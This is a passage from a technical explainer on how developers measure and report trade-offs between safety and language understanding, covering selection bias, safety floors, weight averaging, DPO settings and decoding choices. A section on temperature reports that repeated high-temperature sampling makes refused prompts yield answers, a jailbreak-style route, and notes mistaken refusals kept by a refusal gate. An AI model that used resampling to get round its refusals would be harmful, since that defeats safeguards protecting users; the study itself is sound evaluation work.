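where e is the standard error, s is the standard deviation of the true scores, and κ depends on the number of variants. It is 1.03 for four, 1.27 for six and 1.77 for sixteen. With six variants and a standard error of 2 points, a true spread of 2 points lowers the bias from 2.5 to 1.8 points, and a spread of 5 points lowers it to 0.9. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly finds that the bias is mainly a small-sample problem, which becomes negligible once one model is clearly ahead.

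A safety floor creates the same bias. If a variant's true safety score is 2 points below the floor and the standard error is 2 points, its measured score will be above the floor about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the measured score will be about 3 points too high on average.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These runs reused the same questions for up to 20 rounds, so choosing once among six variants should produce less bias.

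As with a whole front, the remedy is to report scores on a second set of questions. Only the chosen variant and the reference need to answer it, so it requires few extra runs. The second set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which was still as large as a typical gain. The evaluator should report the new score even if it is disappointing.

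An evaluator with no spare questions can widen the confidence interval instead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes a simple version that divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For six variants, the 95 percent interval then extends 2.64 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The paper's own method gives a narrower interval when the winner is far ahead. The simple interval is valid after selection, but the score at its centre is still too high.

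Estimates of selection bias depend on what the selected score is compared with. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned the prompts of 11 models and found that the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score on questions from MMLU-Pro. The reference came from a rule that picks prompts at random, with only slightly higher odds for the better ones, so a good prompt should beat it even on new questions. In the group with the 3.1-point gap, choosing the prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half still gave a result 2.3 points above the reference, so selection bias probably accounts for only about 1 point of the 3.1.

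### Who should set the exchange rate

Whoever is answerable for the product's effects should judge how bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrong one, because the person running the tests has no special knowledge of this. Ideally, people outside the company should also have a say, since the developer gains from a more capable model while strangers may suffer from a less safe one. They should make this judgement before seeing the results, as with the benchmark weights.

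Exchange rates in benchmark points are hard to think about, so it helps to convert points into numbers of responses. Ceyhan (2026) observes in *ParetoChat* that weights are difficult to interpret because their effect depends on the units and scales of the scores. Suppose a product receives one risky request for every 1,000 ordinary questions, and the benchmarks resemble its traffic. Over 100,000 ordinary questions, using 0.6 instead of 0.4 would prevent 9 harmful responses and cause 2,100 more wrong answers, or about 233 wrong answers for each harmful response prevented. With about one risky request per 100 ordinary questions, the figure would be about 23. These figures are rough because benchmarks rarely match real traffic closely, but they are easier to discuss sensibly than a weight of 4.3.

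One argument for a fixed safety floor is that it may be easier to set, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) suggests that experts can often estimate a lower bound more easily than an abstract weight. A floor also limits how much safety a developer can give up for a more capable model. With equal weights, a variant scoring 80 on safety and 73 on understanding would beat the 0.6 setting, despite being 8 points less safe. Chittepu and colleagues argue that trading safety against helpfulness can lead to unacceptable responses in sensitive fields.

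The case for weighing both scores is that a safety floor only separates variants that pass from variants that fail. With a floor of 60 percent, the developer would choose 0.2, although 0.4 is 18 points safer and only 0.7 points less accurate. With a floor of 90 percent, the developer would choose 0.8, which is 3 points safer than 0.6 but 4.7 points less accurate. A floor of 85 percent would also reject a variant that scores 84.9 percent and accept one that scores 85.1 percent.

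Combining a minimum level with an exchange rate is usually better than using either alone. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) does this when choosing corrected responses for training an AI agent. It first discards candidates below minimum levels, including those that only refuse, then finds the Pareto front and uses a weighted score to choose from it. In the invented sweep, a developer using only an exchange rate of 30 would choose the 0.2 setting, which handles just 61 percent of risky prompts safely. If the developer also required a minimum of 75 percent, they would choose 0.4.

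### When the average is the wrong basis

All these rules use average scores, which count every unsafe response equally. Two variants could both score 88 percent on safety when one's failures are all rude answers and the other's include usable instructions for a weapon, and no exchange rate between safety and understanding would distinguish them.

Farzaneh and Simeone discuss limits on the worst part of a distribution instead of its average. In their wireless example, a setting that met the limit on average delay still left more than a tenth of data packets over 10 milliseconds. When they required at least 90 percent of packets to meet the limit, they chose a different setting. A safety evaluator can't copy this directly with pass-or-fail scores, because the 90th percentile of such scores is a pass or a fail. The judge first has to grade how severe each failure is.

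The evaluator can then set a separate limit on severe failures and reject any variant that exceeds it, whatever its average. This needs a large test, because even if none of the sweep's 400 prompts produced a severe failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 percent. For some harms, the developer may want a requirement that applies to every response. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) trains models this way, maximising average usefulness while imposing critical requirements on each example separately. When even one failure would be unacceptable, a trade-off curve can help compare variants, but a good average shouldn't be enough to approve a variant.

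### What to report

A reader with a different exchange rate or a stricter floor should be able to make a different choice from the same results. For that, a report needs to include:

- Every setting the developer tried, including dominated variants and failed training runs, with safety, understanding and over-refusal scores for each.
- The number of questions in each benchmark, the number of groups if questions are related, and the weight of each benchmark in the average.
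- Intervals for the scores and for the differences from the reference, with a note of whether they cover judge error and variation between training runs.
- The judge's name, version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels.
- The exact reference model.
- The decision rule, when the developer fixed it, and which questions were for choosing and which for the final scores.
- Question-level results, with one row for each variant, question and attempt.

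The last item lets readers change the benchmark weights, run paired comparisons and redraw the front. Developers may have good reasons to keep harmful prompts or exam questions private, but they can publish the scores with a number in place of each question's text. If even that is impossible, Miller recommends reporting the correlation between two models' question scores, from which a reader can calculate

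paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If both variants have a standard error of 1 point and the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points. A reader without the correlation would have to assume independence and use 1.4 points.

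## What published curves show about training settings

Developers can change how long a model trains on human preferences, how strongly a penalty holds it near its starting point, and how much of the original model they blend back in afterwards. Each of these settings has its own curve. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared all of them on one model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach behind InstructGPT.)

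### Many sweeps on one model

The team trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions and used the result as their reference model. They then trained it further on Anthropic's data on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the team trained the model on those answers.

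Lin and colleagues measured understanding with tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), French-to-English translation, and common sense (ARC, PIQA and RACE, although RACE is a reading test). As training continued, the average reward rose while reading comprehension and translation got worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined, so someone who stopped early and tested only common sense would have reported an alignment bonus. The paper charts the drops in this model's scores without listing the values, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but can't calculate an exact alignment tax.

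The team then tried several ways of reducing the losses:

| Method | How it works | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a checkpoint from before the end of training | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| L1 penalty | Penalises the total size of the weight changes | Five values, 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Penalises the squares of the weight changes | Five values, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | Ranks (sizes) from 16 to 512 |
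| Distillation | Penalises outputs that differ from the reference model's | 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | Blends the weights from before and after alignment | Blends from 0 to 1 |

All of these methods reduced the tax, but they also lowered the reward. Weight averaging had a better front than nearly all the others.

The preference data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model could earn a higher reward by improving at either, which means the reward isn't a safety score. Methods that train directly on the reward also have an advantage on the reward axis. In a comparison of training methods, picking the highest-reward answers gave a better curve than DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to DPO.

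### Why averaging worked well

The averaging formula applies to each weight in the network separately:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before alignment + α × weight after alignment

If alignment moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.90, averaging with an α of 0.25 gives 0.60. A developer can make a whole curve this way from one training run, whereas testing five penalty values takes five runs. A fair comparison still needs a similar number of settings for each method. Since every averaged variant comes from the same run, an unlucky training seed would affect the whole curve.

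To explain the result, Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier that relies on n weak clues, each of which fails with probability p. Its accuracy increases with (1 − p)√n. Two models trained for similar tasks may rely on partly different clues, and averaging combines them. If the models share n_o clues, averaging multiplies (1 − p)√n by

√(2n / (n + n_o))

The multiplier is 1.41 when the models share no clues, 1.15 when they share half and 1 when they share all of them. If the two tasks have nothing in common, averaging brings no improvement.

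The team reasoned that averaging should help most in a language model's early layers, because these handle features that are useful for almost any task, such as the meanings of words. They tested this by averaging one part of the 26-layer network at a time and leaving the rest as it was after alignment. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. This fits the theory, but the theory is about one-layer classifiers, so it is only a rough guide to a language model.

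These differences between layers led to heterogeneous model averaging, a version that divides the network into three parts and gives each its own α. It keeps the average of the three values fixed and searches for the combination that makes the averaged model most likely to produce about 2,000 high-reward answers written by the aligned model. This improved the front for all three training methods tested. Dividing the network into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the search optimizes only for reward and, with more values to adjust, can raise it in ways that harm other abilities.

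Lin and colleagues also tested the method on two larger models. It again gave a better front than plain averaging in a sweep of α on Zephyr-7B-β, with an open preference model as the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, they report only one setting per model. For Zephyr-7B-β, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent, the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose from 11.3 to 11.5 percent and the reading score from 41.15 to 42.45. The paper gives no confidence intervals. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the gains in win rate equal about ten prompts for the first model and two for the second. The evidence that averaging restored some reading ability without reducing the win rate is therefore better than the evidence that it made the answers more popular.

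The team recommends an α of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without lowering the reward. But by the formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change made by alignment, so it is hard to see how the reward would not fall. Anyone copying the setting should check in the published code which of the two models gets the weight of 0.2.

Two other comparisons repeat experiments from InstructGPT. Averaging worked much better than a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Strengthening that penalty had also worked poorly for OpenAI. Mixing pretraining text back in beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. This fits OpenAI's results, in which mixing removed the drop in scores on SQuAD but not on translation. Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, but that was only about 0.1 percent of the original 1.2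 trillion tokens (pieces of words), so it may have included little text relevant to some abilities.

### Blending a finished model with its pretrained version

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with the instruct versions their developers released. The instruct versions include all the training after pretraining, so these blends cover a larger change than those of Lin and colleagues.

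They also measured calibration. When a well-calibrated model is 70 percent confident in its answers, about 70 percent of them are right. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, with larger groups given more weight. Instruction tuning made this error much larger. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent, while their accuracy changed little.

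The table shows part of the sweep for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The MATH scores cover only the hardest problems. ToxiGen is a test based on toxic statements, and a higher score means the model is safer.

| Weight of instruct model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | MATH | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
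| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 48.5 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At a weight of 0.4, the blend was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either model it came from, and it recovered about 60 percent of the lost calibration. Hu and colleagues give no error bars, but MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error of a paired difference should be close to 0.45 points. The blend led the pretrained model by 1.9 points, about four times that error, and neighbouring blends scored almost as well, so its lead is unlikely to come from selecting a blend that scored well by chance. On GPQA, the best blend led the pretrained model by only 1.1 points. The published percentages imply about 1,200 questions and a standard error of about 1.4 points, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

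Hu and colleagues conclude that blending becomes more effective as models get larger. In the Gemma family, the largest gain over the instruct model on MMLU-Pro was less than 1 point at 4 billion parameters and more than 4 points at both 12 and 27 billion. But in the Qwen family, the gain was 5.1 points at 3 billion parameters and only 2.8 at 7 billion. The best weight also varied, from 0.4 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.9 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a developer can't simply copy it from one model to another.

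Six of the eleven variants are on the front when MMLU-Pro alone is the understanding score, but only the 12-billion-parameter instruct model remains there when the score is the macro average of MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The instruct model has the highest average and the highest ToxiGen score in the sweep, so it dominates every blend. Its average is 48.1, compared with 44.9 for the 0.4 blend, but its lead over the 0.9 blend is only 0.1 points.

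Blending worked better on the 27-billion-parameter model. With a weight of 0.9, the blend matched the instruct model on MATH and beat it on the other three benchmarks, but scored 3 points lower on IFEval. However, the team ran safety tests only on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### The safety cost of blending

The 0.9 blend of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the instruct model, but 28 points lower on ToxiGen. The 0.7 blend had the best ratio, and it still lost 9.4 points on ToxiGen for each point gained on MMLU-Pro. A developer would have to value understanding very highly to accept that. The Qwen model's ToxiGen score also fell by about 25 points at a weight of 0.9, from 82.8 to 58.1.

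These ToxiGen scores are weak evidence about how the models would respond to harmful requests. In the usual version of the test, a model classifies statements as hateful or not, which is different from refusing to write them. The Gemma scores also stay at 43.2 or 43.3 from the pretrained model up to a weight of 0.5, although the other scores change a great deal over that range. A model that labeled every statement the same way would produce a flat line like this. A sweep that tested responses to harmful requests would be much more informative.

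The sudden drop just below a blending weight of 1 also needs explaining. Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score fell similarly, from 73.0 to 39.2 at a weight of 0.9. Safety training and instruction following may depend on small, precise changes to the model's parameters. Alternatively, the blended and official models may have differed in something else, such as a configuration file. A developer could check for such a difference without more training by using the blending software to make a model with a weight of exactly 1, which should score the same as the official instruct model. Testing a few blending weights between 0.9 and 1, which also requires no training, would then show whether any of them keeps most of the safety.

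Raising the weight above 1, to exaggerate the effect of instruction tuning, only hurt performance. At a weight of 2, the Gemma model scored 10.4 on IFEval and 0.6 on MATH.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Early stopping treats the length of training as a setting, which a developer can test on saved checkpoints without another run. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) compared six checkpoints from each of two ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give less weight to power as a value. The model rated actions in everyday scenarios before and after training. Chen and Shen measured the gain on the target value and the coupling, which is how strongly ten broad values, such as security and tradition, changed together across scenarios. They call this coupling a tax even when the other values change for the better, so it doesn't measure lost understanding. In the table, a high gain and a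 low coupling are better.

| Checkpoint (training step) | Gain, DPO | Coupling, DPO | Gain, supervised training | Coupling, supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

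The final checkpoint was off the front for both DPO and supervised training, so keeping only the finished model would have meant missing better checkpoints. DPO made almost all of its gain by step 120, and its coupling was higher at every later checkpoint. Chen and Shen conclude that DPO's gains were comparable to or higher than supervised training's but came with a steeper rise in coupling. The best gain was 0.125 for DPO and 0.029 for supervised training.

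The exact front is uncertain. In the paper's prompting experiments, the coupling had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. The DPO checkpoints at steps 120 and 240 differ by only 0.005 on both measures, so they are effectively tied. The results still support testing several checkpoints.

### A penalty weight with uneven results

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran an unusually fine sweep of β, the main setting in DPO. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

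−log σ( β × [ log(p_new(better) / p_start(better)) − log(p_new(worse) / p_start(worse)) ] )

As before, p_new and p_start are the probabilities from the model in training and the starting model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Pollanen trained three models with 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, and tested them on 14 short questions about logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. Most scores compare the probabilities a model assigns to the right and wrong answers, so a positive score means the right answer is more probable.

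For Mistral-7B, the logic score was −0.40 at the lowest β and −0.38 at the highest. Between them, it was positive at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, but slightly negative at 0.009. Pollanen describes this as a sharp transition and warns that a coarse sweep of β could miss it.

The sharp edges may be noise. When Pollanen trained the model with five seeds at a β of 0.006, the logic scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, so two runs at the same setting would typically differ by about 0.18. The scores at 0.008 and 0.009 differ by 0.22. In another experiment, five runs at 0.010 averaged +0.29, compared with +0.04 for the single run in the sweep. The broad pattern of better logic scores at middle values of β than at either extreme is more credible because those differences are larger. But the logic score covers only three questions, and the model got one of them wrong at every setting.

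The other models responded differently. LLaMA-2-7B kept a negative logic score, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly. Across the 13 settings, LLaMA's DPO margin, which measures how well a model separates better answers from worse ones, had a correlation of −0.91 with its logic score, so choosing the β with the highest margin would tend to select a model with poor logic. For Mistral, the correlation was +0.27. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, peaked at a β of 0.02. Pollanen calls the logic score at that setting strongly negative, but the published value is −0.02, which is practically zero.

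Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger alignment pressure. In the usual derivation of DPO, which Lin and colleagues set out in an appendix, β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)

so a larger β means less change. Two hundred steps of training may not get close to that ideal, so the measured scores remain useful, but readers shouldn't assume that the models with a high β are the most heavily aligned.

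Pollanen also tested whether the order of training matters. One set of models trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the second set had a lower average logic score (−0.12 compared with +0.29, p = 0.032). It also did worse on formatting (p = 0.021) and resistance to false claims (p = 0.109). None of the three results is significant after Holm's correction. The second set also trained for twice as long, and Lin and colleagues had found that longer training made several abilities worse. A third set trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the effect of order from that of length.

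Lin and colleagues found another sharp change when they trained OpenLLaMA-3B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Lowering the drift penalty from 0.3 to 0.05 increased the final reward, as expected. Below 0.05, the model collapsed during training and began refusing questions or writing incomplete sentences. They saw this in more than 20 runs, so it is stronger evidence than a jump between single runs. They ran the chosen PPO setting with three seeds and kept the best model, so their PPO curve probably looks better than a typical run.

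### Restricting the safety update

Penalties and averaging shrink the whole change that alignment makes, including the useful part. Some newer methods are designed to remove only the part that damages other abilities.

The method of Sun and colleagues, from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, starts by calculating the gradient of the loss on several small sets of general data. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. The method turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the part of the safety gradient g that lies along them:

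restricted gradient = g − U(Uᵀg)

The method recalculates U from time to time because the directions change as the model trains. Suppose a model had only two weights, with a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a general gradient along the first weight. The restricted gradient would be (0, 4). A small step along it would leave the general loss almost unchanged but reduce the safety loss only 64 percent as fast, because the squared length of the gradient falls from 25 to 16. If the two gradients pointed in the same or opposite directions, the restricted gradient would be zero and training would make no progress on safety.

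The rule removes the parts of a safety update that overlap with general ability, whether they would help or harm it, so the method gives up some possible gains to avoid losses.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of individual layers instead of the loss. They run general data through the original model and record the inputs to each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. If the safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

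(W + Δ)K = WK

so the layer produces the same outputs as before on that data. The method finds the directions that the general data doesn't use and restricts the safety updates to them. It calculates these directions once, before training, and drops the usual drift penalty.

General data with many more tokens than dimensions may use every direction at least slightly. Niu and colleagues therefore also allow updates in directions that the data uses less than a numerical cut-off. This makes the guarantee approximate even for the recorded data, and for other text it depends on how closely that text resembles the sample. A higher cut-off would let safety training update more directions but protect general ability less, so it is a natural setting to sweep.

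### One point per method

Lin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues varied their settings enough to draw curves. The studies of restricted updates mainly compare finished models, with one result per method. Sun and colleagues report that their method, used with supervised training followed by DPO, raised the average performance gain from 33.98 to 42.74 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.74 to 32.98 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It is hard to calculate a tax from an average gain, because the average doesn't show how much understanding the model kept.

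Niu and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on seven safety benchmarks with almost no loss on seven general ones, using 40 percent of a public safety dataset. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their baselines include three versions of DPO that amount to a coarse sweep of the training data. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded against the Llama model 7.5 percent of the time before any of this training, 57.3 percent after training on helpfulness preferences, 15.6 percent after training on a mixture and 5.7 percent after training on safety preferences.

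They report standard deviations over three runs, which is more than most of these studies do. But the original Llama model, which they didn't train, also has one, of 0.4 points on HarmBench. That variation must come from repeating the test, so the other standard deviations may not include differences between training runs.

SAVeR², described earlier, also reports one finished model for each size. The three methods used different models, data and tests, so we can't tell from their published results which has the lowest tax.

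A single point can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a model starts with (safety, understanding) scores of (60, 70), and ordinary safety training moves it to (95, 62). A new method reaches (84, 66), losing half as much understanding, which might reasonably count as an improvement. But averaging the weights of the ordinary safety-trained model and the starting model might give (86, 67), which is better on both scores and needs no new training technique. Sun and colleagues include a merged model among their baselines, which is good practice. A full sweep of merges would be a stronger test and would take little compute beyond the evaluation.

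### Whether the tax is inherent

Niu and colleagues regard the safety tax as essentially a problem with gradients, which a method that restricts them properly should avoid. Sun and colleagues consider interference between gradients only one of several causes, along with the choice of training data, badly calibrated refusals and the benchmarks themselves. Lin and colleagues reduced the tax without eliminating it, and suggest that future work look for a theoretical lower limit.

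A sweep can show that a tax is avoidable on a given set of tests by finding a single variant that is just as safe and has no important loss of understanding. It can't show that a tax is inherent, because that would require ruling out every possible variant, including those from methods nobody has invented yet. If OpenAI had tested only the drift penalty, InstructGPT's 18-point loss on SQuAD might have looked inherent to training on human feedback, but mixing in pretraining text removed it.

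Some of the tax follows directly from what developers want a safe model to do. Hu and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which a lower score counts as safer. In their sweep of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the blends with weights from 0.1 to 0.7 scored higher than both original models on both MMLU-Pro and WMDP. If knowledge of a subject lowers a model's safety score and raises its understanding score, the model can't get full marks on both tests, whatever the training method. An evaluator can estimate how much this matters by removing the questions on that subject from the understanding test and recalculating the tax.

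## What published curves show about decoding settings

A developer can also move a finished model along a trade-off curve by changing how it produces text. This requires no retraining, so testing many closely spaced settings takes little compute. Researchers have published results for changing the temperature, mixing in a second model's word choices, steering a model's internal activations, and switching off a reasoning model's reasoning. Most of these studies measured safety at many settings but language understanding at one or none.

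### How the settings work

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of T = 1, a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99 percent of the time and with "Sure" 1 percent of the time. At T = 2, the ratio of 99 to 1 shrinks to its square root, about 10 to 1, so the model starts with "Sure" 9 percent of the time. At T = 0, called greedy decoding, it always starts with a refusal. Most software also truncates the list of possible tokens, for example by sampling only from the 20 most probable.

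Mixing uses a second, usually safer model as a helper:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α × helper's probability

Steering changes the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The steering vector v is the difference between the average activations on examples that show a behaviour and the average on examples that don't. While the model generates text, the software adds αv to each activation h, where α is the steering strength.

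### Testing both axes at the same setting

The main risk in a temperature sweep is using an understanding score that temperature can't affect. Many programs score multiple-choice tests without generating any text, by checking which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. Temperature changes the probabilities but not their order, so the top letter and the score stay the same. If safety falls as temperature rises, lowering the temperature then appears to improve safety without reducing understanding.

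Raising the temperature can drastically worsen the answers users see. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test of Llama 3.1 8B with its default truncation, in which a detector flagged 70.5 percent of answers as degenerate text at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97 percent at 2.0. A multiple-choice score based on the model's most probable answer letter would have been the same as at temperature 0.

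The model therefore has to generate its answers to both the safety test and the language understanding test at the setting under study, with the same truncation. An evaluator who scores each question by the probability of the correct option, instead of by the most probable letter, has to apply the temperature to those probabilities first. Mixing and steering can change which letter is most probable, but only if the testing software also applies them to the understanding test.

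Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy, as evaluators sometimes do. In the earlier example of evenly spread difficulty, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between answers to the same question. If the questions are true or false, then at temperature 0 the model gets half of them right every time and the other half wrong every time, because it always gives its more probable answer. This removes the variance between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

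With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both the original temperature and temperature 0. Ten answers per question would cut it to 1/10 at the original temperature but would not change it at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature also changes what the test measures, because a question the model gets right 70 percent of the time becomes one it always gets right.

### Temperature and refusals

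Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, about half of them harmful. They first found the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They used a different truncation rule for Llama in this experiment, which kept its text coherent.

At a temperature of 2.0, the models still gave a coherent refusal 91.9 percent of the time on average. But a user who asks ten times has a better chance of getting an answer. The first three columns of numbers show the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The last column shows this share for the team's own method, described below.

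| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 2.0, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

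The share rose with temperature for every model, but it was already above 10 percent for five of the seven at the ordinary temperature of 1.0. If every prompt carried the same 8.1 percent risk on each try, ten tries would give a share of 57 percent. All the shares are lower than that because the risk varies across prompts and because some of the lost refusals were replaced by degenerate text, which the table doesn't count.

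The team's method, refusal-gated decoding, starts each answer greedily and compares the opening words with a list of known refusals. If they match, it finishes the answer greedily and returns it. If not, it discards them and samples a new answer at the high temperature. This raised the average share of refusals preserved at a temperature of 2.0 from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. It also added 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the typical response time for prompts the model doesn't refuse. It preserved more refusals than ordinary sampling in 207 of 210 comparisons across models, datasets and random seeds, and tied in the other three.

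However, the gate preserves mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3.5 9B refused 128 of the 200 JailbreakBench prompts, only 100 of which are harmful, so at least 28 refusals were mistaken. For Llama at a temperature of 2.0, the gate raised the share of preserved refusals by 6 to 8 points on the three datasets. The share of prompts handled correctly, with harmful ones refused and harmless ones answered, rose by only 1 to 2 points.

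The team's main measures don't include an understanding score. The gate leaves the sampling of nearly all other answers unchanged, so it can't prevent any loss of accuracy from a high temperature. A developer who needs varied text at high temperature has good reason to use the gate, but would still have to measure that loss.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in two reasoning models trained with its safety method, PreSafe. Attacks succeeded more often as temperature rose, and on WildJailbreak the success rate climbed steeply at temperatures above 0.8. Looser truncation also made attacks more successful, but by less. This sweep doesn't plot attack success against language understanding either.

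### Switching the reasoning off

The same paper contains a better two-sided comparison, between versions of DeepSeek-R1 that write out their reasoning before answering and the same models with reasoning switched off. The table gives macro averages calculated from the published scores. Understanding covers AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA, and safety is 100 minus the average attack success rate on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and HarmBench.

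| Model | Variant | Safety | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Reasoning on | 26.9 | 60.7 |
| 7B | Reasoning off | 87.0 | 44.0 |
| 7B | PreSafe training, reasoning on | 89.5 | 61.0 |
| 8B | Reasoning on | 43.9 | 56.6 |
| 8B | Reasoning off | 86.4 | 39.9 |
| 8B | PreSafe training, reasoning on | 93.1 | 59.7 |
| 14B | Reasoning on | 43.5 | 66.6 |
| 14B | Reasoning off | 93.7 | 45.4 |
| 14B | PreSafe training, reasoning on | 99.4 | 64.7 |

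Turning reasoning off raised the models' safety scores by 43 to 60 points and lowered their understanding scores by 17 to 21 points. PreSafe trains a model to decide, before it starts reasoning, whether to refuse, using the model's own decisions with reasoning off as examples. The trained variants dominate the ones with reasoning off at all three sizes, so a developer who can retrain the model has little reason to accept the large loss in understanding.

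The judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably inflates the attack success rates. When Chen and colleagues compared four candidate judges, 23 percent of the answers GPT-4o-mini labeled unsafe were safe according to the combined verdicts. The team also didn't test over-refusal with reasoning off, so some of the safety measured in that setting may come from refusing too much.

The coding results in this comparison are an example of the trap. Every model scored the same on two coding tests with reasoning on and off. The 7B model, for example, scored 39.6 percent on HumanEval Plus both times. Chen and colleagues explain that their coding evaluation doesn't use the reasoning. Someone who plotted safety against coding would conclude that switching the reasoning off doesn't hurt coding performance.

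### Mixing in a safer model

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) published a sweep of the mixing weight for their method, AlignBeam. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, and the helper was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The two models tokenize text differently, so AlignBeam converts the helper's 50 most probable tokens to text and looks up the matching tokens in the main model's vocabulary. It mixes the two models' probabilities for only the first six tokens, and the main model writes the rest alone. AlignBeam generates three candidate answers this way, and a small judge model picks the safest.

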